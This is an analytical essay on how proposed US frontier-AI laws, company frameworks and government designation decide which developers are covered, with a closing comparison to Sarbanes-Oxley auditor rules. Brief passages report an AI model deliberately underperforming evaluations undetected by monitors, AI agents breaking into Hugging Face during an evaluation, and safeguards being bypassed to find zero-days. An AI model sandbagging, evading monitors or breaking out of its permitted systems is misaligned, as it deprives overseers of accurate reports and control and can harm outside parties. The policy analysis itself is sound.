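| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
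| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire a compliance auditor every year; register every year; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also retain a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

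The dollar figures are three-year totals, so a developer can enter the top tier by averaging about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending a year. The middle-tier averages are about $17 million in revenue and $333 million in spending. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the upper tiers as keyed to spending, and the low revenue figures fit that description. Few companies other than laboratories with almost no products could spend $1 billion on AI in three years and earn less than $50 million.

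A developer must meet both conditions to enter a higher tier, and it must check whether it does on the first day of every month. It can therefore move up a tier sooner than under the state laws, which use figures from the previous calendar year. A developer that enters the middle tier has 90 days to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register, whereas Illinois allows 90 days only for hiring the auditor.

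#### Differences from the state tiers

The federal and state tests can put the same company in different tiers. A developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and has $600 million in annual revenue, but has spent only $900 million on AI development in three years, is a large frontier developer in California, New York and Illinois. It would be in the lowest federal tier. Another developer with $200 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years is in the lighter state tier, but would be in the middle federal tier.

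The lowest federal tier is stricter than its state counterpart in two ways. Developers must report any theft of a frontier model's parameters or any loss of control over the model, even if nobody is hurt. They can also be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that reported an incident 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. Under the three state laws, a developer below the revenue threshold faces no such fine.

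However, the bill's release reports have the same weakness as California's basic reports. They must cover the catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework, but a developer in the lowest tier does not need a framework. If it has none, its report may give the model's languages and intended uses without mentioning any dangers.

### Why only the top tier needs a verification organisation

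The annual audit in the middle tier is similar to the one in Illinois. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. A very large developer must have that audit and also retain an "independent verification organisation", which judges whether the framework and the developer's other safety measures are good enough.

The bill's test for "good enough" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Judging this is much harder than checking whether a company ran the tests it promised. The organisation must report at least every six months, to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any failings, and the organisation then has seven days to give an opinion on the plan. If the organisation finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic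 risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Neither the bill nor the sponsors' summary explains why only the top tier has this duty. Obernolte comes closest to giving a reason in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, where he says the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models.

A shortage of qualified organisations is probably part of the explanation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* finds that no healthy market for such verification exists yet. If every developer above 10^26 operations needed a verification organisation at once, the few that qualified might spend their time on developers far behind the best. The bill allows for the shortage by delaying the duty until a year after the department has licensed the first organisation with room for a client. It also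 requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many organisations there are and whether they can meet demand.

Cost is another likely reason. If verification cost $20 million a year, it would add 0.6 per cent to the AI budget of a developer just inside the top tier, but 6 per cent to that of one just inside the middle tier. Still, spending is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer that spends $8 billion in three years can have a model as capable as a rival's that cost $12 billion. Nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its safety measures were adequate.

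### What counts as AI development spending

The bill's spending test is much broader than the compute-cost tests in SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act. It counts all amounts attributable to developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, which would include wages, data and failed experiments. It also covers AI in general, unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition. A car maker that had spent $10 billion on self-driving software would therefore meet the spending condition for the top tier, but the bill would not apply to it unless it had also trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The compute threshold thus excludes the kind of company that Ball and Ramakrishnan's narrower definition would exclude.

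Spending counts regardless of its accounting treatment, so a developer that buys chips can't reduce its total by spreading their cost over several years. But the definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers, and developers often use the same chips for that and for development. Suppose a developer's only AI spending is $20 billion on chips. It meets the $10 billion condition if it attributes half of that to development, but is $1 billion short if it attributes 45 per cent. The bill has no rule for dividing such costs, and outsiders can't easily check how a developer has done it.

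Spending on security and evaluation also counts toward the $1 billion threshold, so a developer just below it would have a reason to run fewer tests, although safety work is unlikely to be a large part of its budget. The European Commission, by contrast, left safety tests out of its compute total.

Like the state laws, the bill adds the figures of affiliates to the developer's own, but its definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that is under such control. Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns the developer directly. Suppose a parent with $30 billion in revenue directly owns a laboratory that has spent $12 billion in three years and earned $1 billion. The laboratory is in the top tier if the parent's revenue counts, but otherwise it is in the middle tier and needs no verification organisation.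 A court might well read the definition as including direct ownership, but the company could argue against that.

### Powers that do not follow the tiers

The bill's strongest power applies to every frontier developer. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Breaking an order can bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

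But the government would have far less information about the lowest tier than about the others. Developers in that tier have no auditor, no verification organisation and no duty to report quarterly on internal use. The Secretary would depend mainly on the developers' own incident reports and on tips from the public, so an order might come late.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and could raise any of them by regulation but not lower them. The reviews would take into account inflation and advances in algorithms and hardware, with the aim of covering only the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Inflation is a reason to raise the dollar figures, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute figure, which only Congress could do. The one-way rule protects small companies from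 officials who want to expand their powers, but it also lets dangerous models fall below the threshold as methods improve.

The ban on state laws also covers many more developers than the federal duties do. States could no longer impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this provision is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. But the provision defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except companies that only deploy one. It therefore protects Developer C from state rules on these subjects without giving C any federal duties in their place. A state could not revive the distillation clause from New York's first bill.

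### Anthropic's draft and its wider entry point

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would be subject to such a law, gave a few congressional offices its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, in autumn 2026. Politico published the draft on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents proposals from a framework the company had released earlier in the year.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a single tier. It covers developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual budget for AI research and development exceeds $1 billion. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the tier as covering only the largest developers.

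The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, which makes the financial test more important. A wealthy laboratory that trained an efficient model with 9 × 10^25 operations would be covered, while the FRONTIER Act would leave it out if it had never trained a larger one. This is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, because the compute threshold mainly excludes companies with no large model. Either revenue or spending can satisfy the financial test, so a laboratory with no sales can qualify through its spending, whereas the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition keeps it in the lowest tier. Only revenue from AI counts, which leaves out a retailer's ordinary sales, but a retailer that uses AI to recommend products would need a rule for how much of each sale to count as AI revenue.

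Few start-ups would have any duties under the two-part test, because few spend $1 billion a year on research. A law with only the compute threshold would reach many more companies. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026, compared with 24 above 10^26. Under such a law, a start-up that raised enough money for one training run above the threshold would owe the same duties as the largest laboratories.

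#### Objections from safety advocates

Most of the safety advocates' objections concern what the draft would do to covered developers rather than which developers it covers. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, called the draft "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, considered it fairly reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in its rulemaking and emergency powers. He added that someone who distrusted the executive branch might want to limit those powers.

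One dispute does involve tiers, because Anthropic's draft would have outside evaluators review every covered developer, while the FRONTIER Act reserves the verification of safety measures for the top tier. Anthropic's approach would give more developers an outside review, but each review might be worth less. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the evaluators could certify themselves and would need no licence. Bullock expects them to compete by offering cheap audits that cause the developer little trouble.

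The level of harm at which the government can act is also disputed. As Baker Botts describes the draft, the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of serious harm in the near future, meaning more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. thezvi considers the figures too high, citing the break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in the summer of 2026.

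Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the figures came from California's law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He also said the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures of $1 billion and 50 people for its emergency orders, so the objection applies to both. Under either text, however, the government could act on a risk of such harm before any harm occurred, and a smaller break-in might be good evidence of that risk.

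Hashim also criticises the draft's effect on the states. He reports that it would override much the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act would, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Cimino conceded that this language was not precise enough and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

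### One tier for a handful of developers

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a different single tier in August 2026. Its blueprint covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. ARI wants to limit the law to a handful of well-resourced developers, where it believes the most serious risks are concentrated.

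At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so a developer that has just finished one meets the spending condition, much as in New York's first bill. But a developer that later spends a year selling its existing model and trains very little would leave the law's scope, even if the model were still in use. The three-year period in the FRONTIER Act avoids that problem.

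ARI has no revenue test and no lighter tier. Government examiners would check from the outset whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Licensed private organisations might later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always decide whether frameworks are adequate. According to ARI, the government can keep the necessary expertise but may lack the staff to examine every developer as their number grows. The FRONTIER Act responds to the same shortage by limiting which developers need verification, whereas ARI limits which developers the law covers.

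ARI's blueprint would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule, adjust it as compute becomes a worse guide to ability, and eventually replace it with a workable definition based on what models can do. Anthropic's framework also suggests that a capability threshold may make sense in time.

### The four developers under the federal proposals

| Developer | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | ARI's blueprint |
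|---|---|---|---|
| A | Top tier | Covered | Covered |
| B | Lowest tier while it has no revenue | Covered if it spends more than $1 billion on AI research in a year | Covered if it spent $100 million on training in the past year |
| C | No duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| D | Probably no duties | Probably not covered | Not covered |

Developer A, with $40 billion in annual revenue and $50 billion of AI spending over three years, easily exceeds every threshold. It would need a compliance auditor and a verification organisation under the FRONTIER Act.

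B has spent $3 billion, three times what the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act requires if all of it falls within the 36 months, but it stays in the lowest tier because it has no revenue. If B releases a product and starts earning $10 million a month, its total reaches $60 million after six months, and it enters the middle tier on the first day of the seventh. At $120 million a year, it would never become a large frontier developer under the state laws. Anthropic's test depends on when B spent its money. If B spent exactly $1 billion in each of three years, it never exceeded the annual figure, but if it spent the same total in two years, it exceeded that figure in at least one of them.

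D fine-tuned a published model with 10^24 operations. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. The natural reading excludes D, as it does under the state laws. If a court read the definition more broadly, D would need both its retail revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to be in a higher tier. A retailer of its size might spend that much on warehouse robots and product recommendations, since the bill counts every kind of AI.

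C remains outside all three proposals. Its 8 × 10^24 operations are only 20 per cent below Anthropic's compute threshold, but a slightly larger training run would not bring it in, because it earns $200 million a year and spends far less than $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers come closest to reaching C. If the Secretary suspended the larger model that C used as a teacher, the order would extend to models later trained in substantial part on the teacher's outputs, but not to C's existing model. If C trained a new model this way, the order would bind C only if C had a corporate connection to the teacher's developer, or knew of the order and acted together with someone it bound.

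## Capability thresholds: developers' own levels and government designation

A threshold based on a model's capabilities could cover Developer C, which all three federal proposals leave out. Some developers already set their own capability thresholds, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set a classified one for cyber capabilities.

### Compute, capability and risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose different uses for compute, capability and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is an initial filter for selecting models for closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler also argued. A capability threshold marks the point at which a developer needs more safeguards or has to pause. A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe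 flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

The risk from a model with a given capability depends on who can use it. Suppose that 200 criminal groups try each year to cause $1 billion in damage through a cyberattack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.2 per cent. A new model that doubled every group's chance would raise the total to about 0.4 per cent, which would break a rule that no model may add more than 0.1 percentage points. If the developer's checks prevented all but 50 of the groups from using the same model, the total would rise only to 0.25 per cent, which the rule allows.

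Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the best in principle, but nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a particular capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk would exceed that level without further safeguards. Otherwise, a threshold for cyberattacks might allow far more risk than one for biological weapons without anyone intending it.

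According to Koessler and colleagues, developers in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have good defences.

### Difficulties in using capability to define a law's scope

Before training, a developer can calculate how much compute it will use but can only forecast the model's capabilities. Testing unfinished versions helps, but a law that requires developers to protect a model from theft during training has to apply before most of the test results are available.

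The results also depend on how the developer runs the tests. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, at its most capable settings and with the best available software for using tools. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to make the model perform better. A developer that tested only the version it planned to sell, with refusals in place, could report a much lower score for the same model.

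A fixed test written into a law would also become less reliable as its questions spread. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that the model might have seen test material during training, a problem known as contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

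A model may also score below its real ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. The finding comes from adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that Astra does this on its own. But a regulator relying on test scores would need a way to detect deliberate underperformance.

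Finally, someone has to judge whether the test results show that a model has reached a capability threshold. One of OpenAI's definitions concerns attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two experts who agree on every test result could still disagree about how many systems count as "many". A compute threshold such as 10^26 operations requires less judgment, because applying it is mostly arithmetic.

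### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks from their models intolerable. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies based on model capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched particular capabilities with particular safety measures. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

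For cybersecurity, OpenAI defines the levels as follows. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations | Protect the model from theft; have safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own harmful actions before large-scale internal use |
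| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone | Have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release; halt further development until it has specified standards adequate for this level |

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, when it applied the level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. This fits its framework, under which the company starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even if it hasn't made a formal decision. A company can put itself in a stricter tier while the evidence is incomplete, but a regulator would find that harder because it would have to justify the burden to a company that disagreed.

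Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the next level, Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring took about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitored. It took these measures partly because of the threshold and partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July.

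By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had chained unknown flaws to escape a browser's protections and run commands on the computer. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, having concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

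Astra reached customers 27 days after OpenAI first warned that it might be Critical. The level brought delays, restrictions and extra monitoring, but did not prohibit release. OpenAI also continued smaller-scale development of the model under stricter controls. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this satisfied the duty to halt development, because OpenAI decides both when a model has become Critical and when its standards for that level are adequate. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but on 18 August it still described the revision as future work.

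### When a company judges its own model

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, so the people responsible for sales also decide whether a model needs expensive safeguards. A committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI involves outside testers if they are available and it decides that a release needs deeper testing.

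There are practical reasons to let developers judge whether their own models have reached a threshold. The developer has the unreleased model, knows how it was trained, and can respond to a worrying result within a day. With Astra, OpenAI gave a public warning before it was sure and accepted costly delays, which is some evidence that a company will act against its short-term commercial interest. But it did this a few weeks after a public failure, when it had strong reasons to look careful. A company under less scrutiny might interpret the same results as less serious.

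Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that a developer would avoid looking for dangers if finding one brought it under the law. Koessler and colleagues describe a related problem with risk thresholds. Fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate. The same problem applies to capability tests, because a developer can get a low result by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

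The standard for safeguards is also loose. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk is very vague and could apply to any level of danger. But the framework also requires OpenAI's staff to list the ways harm could occur, choose a safeguard for each, and decide in advance how effective each safeguard must be. A reviewer can then check the safeguards against those requirements, although OpenAI still sets them.

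OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that strict controls on one model achieve less once attackers can use another. But this makes a developer's duties at a given level depend on how careless its competitors are.

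State laws that require large frontier developers to follow their published frameworks turn some of these promises into legal duties, but the developers still write the thresholds. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice.

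OpenAI has since added more internal checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a process in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because it needed more time to meet its standards. This process is stricter than testing a model once before release, but it is still OpenAI's own.

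#### A proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed thresholds for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building models above each level, and the first level would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common thresholds would make it easier for developers to be cautious, because a developer that paused would lose less ground to its rivals.

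To measure how advanced a model is, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which indicates how well the model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p* over all tokens)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better.

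OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. One reason is that laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, so that the values of −ln *p* add up to 3,000 for each. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their perplexities are e^3 (about 20) and e^2 (about 7.4), although they predicted the passage equally well.

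Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which was Caputo's main objection to counting training compute. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity could show that a developer had trained a better model with the same compute, but it measures general skill at prediction and is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a browser. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

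### Designation by the National Security Agency

The US government has begun to judge the cyber capabilities of AI models itself. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of military systems, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

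The order's only criterion is a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". It contains no compute figure, revenue test or list of dangerous abilities. As WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out, the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities". The definition seems likely to emerge from the classified process.

The statutes impose legal duties on covered developers, whereas designation under this order brings a model into a programme that is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order requires agencies to set up the programme and to look for ways to give critical services, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, access to covered models for their own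 defence. Its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers can ask about their own models, but the public can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

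The programme may not be fully voluntary in practice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that laboratories probably cooperated while the framework was being written because they expected to be worse off if they resisted. She mentions a two-week period when only selected organisations could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a nineteen-day shutdown of two Anthropic models, about which Anthropic had no choice.

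### The export restriction of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

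Another company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find zero-days and write working attacks. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also considered the reported weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). If Anthropic was right, a published criterion applied evenly would have covered either its rivals' models as well as its own or no company's models.

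On 26 June, a second letter let some trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then and planned to restore access the next day.

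The executive order's statement about mandatory licensing did not prevent any of this, because it only limits what officials can do under one section of the order. The department relied on export law, citing one power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and another to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised in three opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

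Anthropic might not have foreseen the order even if a capability threshold had been published, because officials were reportedly reacting to a way around its safeguards. To predict such an order, a developer would also need to know how well its safeguards had to work and how quickly it could fix a failure.

### Flexibility and predictability

The restriction shows that speed is the main advantage of acting without a published threshold. Officials could respond to a new method of attack without waiting for a rule that described it. Keeping the tests secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass them, and avoids revealing to foreign governments what American agencies can detect. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that researchers don't yet know how to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to publish.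 On this view, early access mainly gives the government a head start on new abilities, which it may want to keep private.

Other developers, however, could not tell from the June order what to avoid. Just Security notes that observers could only speculate about whether the government had singled out Anthropic, with which it was already in dispute. When officials give no criterion, courts and competitors have little to compare the decision with, and laboratories can't build the required safeguard in advance.

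De Mooy accepts that security reviews before release are reasonable, but wants the government to publish the thresholds and time limits while keeping its methods secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with thresholds based on encryption key length or chip performance. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company knows the key length from its own design but may have to submit a model to learn whether it exceeds a classified cyber threshold. De Mooy's suggestion of a public screen based on compute or capability is more workable, because it would tell developers when to submit a model, even if they couldn't predict the result. Mayer Brown similarly suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical parameters for the models that concern it.

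Officials would still need some discretion for dangers that no published threshold anticipated. The EU's power to designate models under Annex XIII shows that a legislature can grant this discretion along with published criteria and a right to request reassessment. The June order came with no public criteria or reasons.

### The four developers under a capability threshold

Developer A's model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, so it is likely to be among the most capable, but a capability threshold would not cover it until tests confirmed a dangerous ability. The same would be true of Developer B's model. B's lack of revenue, which puts it in a light tier under the state laws, would not matter, and a rule like OpenAI's Critical level would apply even if B never released its model.

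Compute and revenue tests can miss C because it came close to the frontier through distillation. A capability threshold would cover C's model if it could find and exploit zero-days, however little C had spent building it. OpenAI's framework covers distilled models whose abilities increase unexpectedly, but it applies only to OpenAI's own models.

Someone would first have to test C's model, and a law that required tests only above 10^25 operations would miss it. A lower compute threshold would also cover many harmless models. The law could limit the cost of testing by copying OpenAI's two stages, in which every covered model goes through automated tests and experts examine only the models with worrying results.

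The timing matters more for C than for the others because its model is open-weight. Once people have downloaded the parameters, neither C nor the government can recall them, and a suspension like the one in June would achieve little. Testers would also have to fine-tune the model before its release, as an attacker could. The US programme might never examine the model. According to Semafor, Politico reported that the government would vet only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software. C could volunteer its model for vetting, but it would have little reason to.

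D, the retailer, only lightly fine-tuned a published model. Most of the original's abilities would probably remain, so if the original crossed a cyber threshold, D's copy might cross it too. Compute and revenue tests can exclude D based on who did the training, but a capability threshold alone can't, because it depends only on what the model can do. The law would have to specify whether its duties fall on the original developer, on anyone who increases a model's dangerous abilities, or on everyone who has a copy. The last option would make a retailer responsible for protecting parameters that anyone can already download.

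## Auditors and lawyers of listed companies: a separate tier inside a profession

American accountants and lawyers already needed a licence to practise when the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* put heavier duties on those who work for listed companies. Congress passed the act after a series of accounting scandals. The energy company Enron, which had hidden much of its debt from investors, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted in June 2002 that it had misstated billions of dollars in costs. President Bush signed the act five weeks later.

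An auditor examines an organisation's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. State boards of accountancy license auditors, and state laws reflect the ethics code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main body. That code requires every auditor to be independent of the client, both in fact and in appearance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left the boards and the code in place and added a second set of rules for firms that audit "issuers", broadly the companies that must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

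The two groups differed somewhat before 2002. NASBA's *Assessing the Impact* (2003), a briefing by the national association of state accountancy boards, explains that the SEC had already banned most of the consulting services that the Act prohibits. But the SEC's rules had developed over many years and contained exceptions, most of which it removed after the Act. Congress therefore widened an existing difference between the two groups and created a separate regulator for the stricter rules.

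### A regulator for one part of the profession

That regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the SEC supervises. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing an issuer. The PCAOB sets standards for these audits, inspects the firms, and can suspend them or cancel their registration. Issuers fund the PCAOB in proportion to their market value.

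Accountants are a minority on the PCAOB. The Act gives it five members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants. In 2003, accountants held a majority on every state board except California's. NASBA reports that even the lay members of state boards supported accountant majorities, because so many decisions are technical. Consumer groups replied that accountants have a conflict of interest when they judge other accountants, however good their intentions. Congress accepted that objection for auditors of listed companies and left the states to decide for other accountants.

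Registration makes it easy to tell who is in the stricter tier. The tier covers firms that audit issuers, so a firm knows before it signs a contract whether the work would put it there. According to the regional magazine Smart Business, the overwhelming majority of accounting firms are not registered to audit public companies and so fall outside the tier.

Section 209 of the Act tells state regulators to decide for themselves which standards are right for unregistered firms, considering the size of the firms and of their clients. It also tells them not to presume that the PCAOB's standards suit small and medium-sized practices.

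### The extra duties

| Subject | Auditor of a listed company | Auditor of a private company in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting for an audit client | Eight kinds banned; most other services need approval from the client's audit committee | Allowed if the auditor remains independent under the code and state rules |
| Change of partner | Lead and reviewing partners leave after five years | No general requirement |
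| Outside checks | PCAOB inspection every year, or at least every three years | Peer review by another firm, which 39 state boards required |

Section 201 bars a listed company's auditor from also providing it with bookkeeping, design of financial information systems, valuations, actuarial work, internal audit, management or personnel functions, investment services, or legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit. An auditor that does this work may later have to check its own figures, or may hesitate to challenge a client that pays well for consulting. The problem went far beyond Enron. NASBA cites a 2001 review of 3,000 companies by Karen Nelson of Stanford, which found that most of them paid their auditor more for consulting than for the audit.

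The ban applies only to services for the firm's audit clients, so a firm can still design the accounting system of a company it does not audit. It may also give tax advice to an audit client if the client's audit committee, a group of directors, approves in advance. The PCAOB can ban other services or exempt particular cases.

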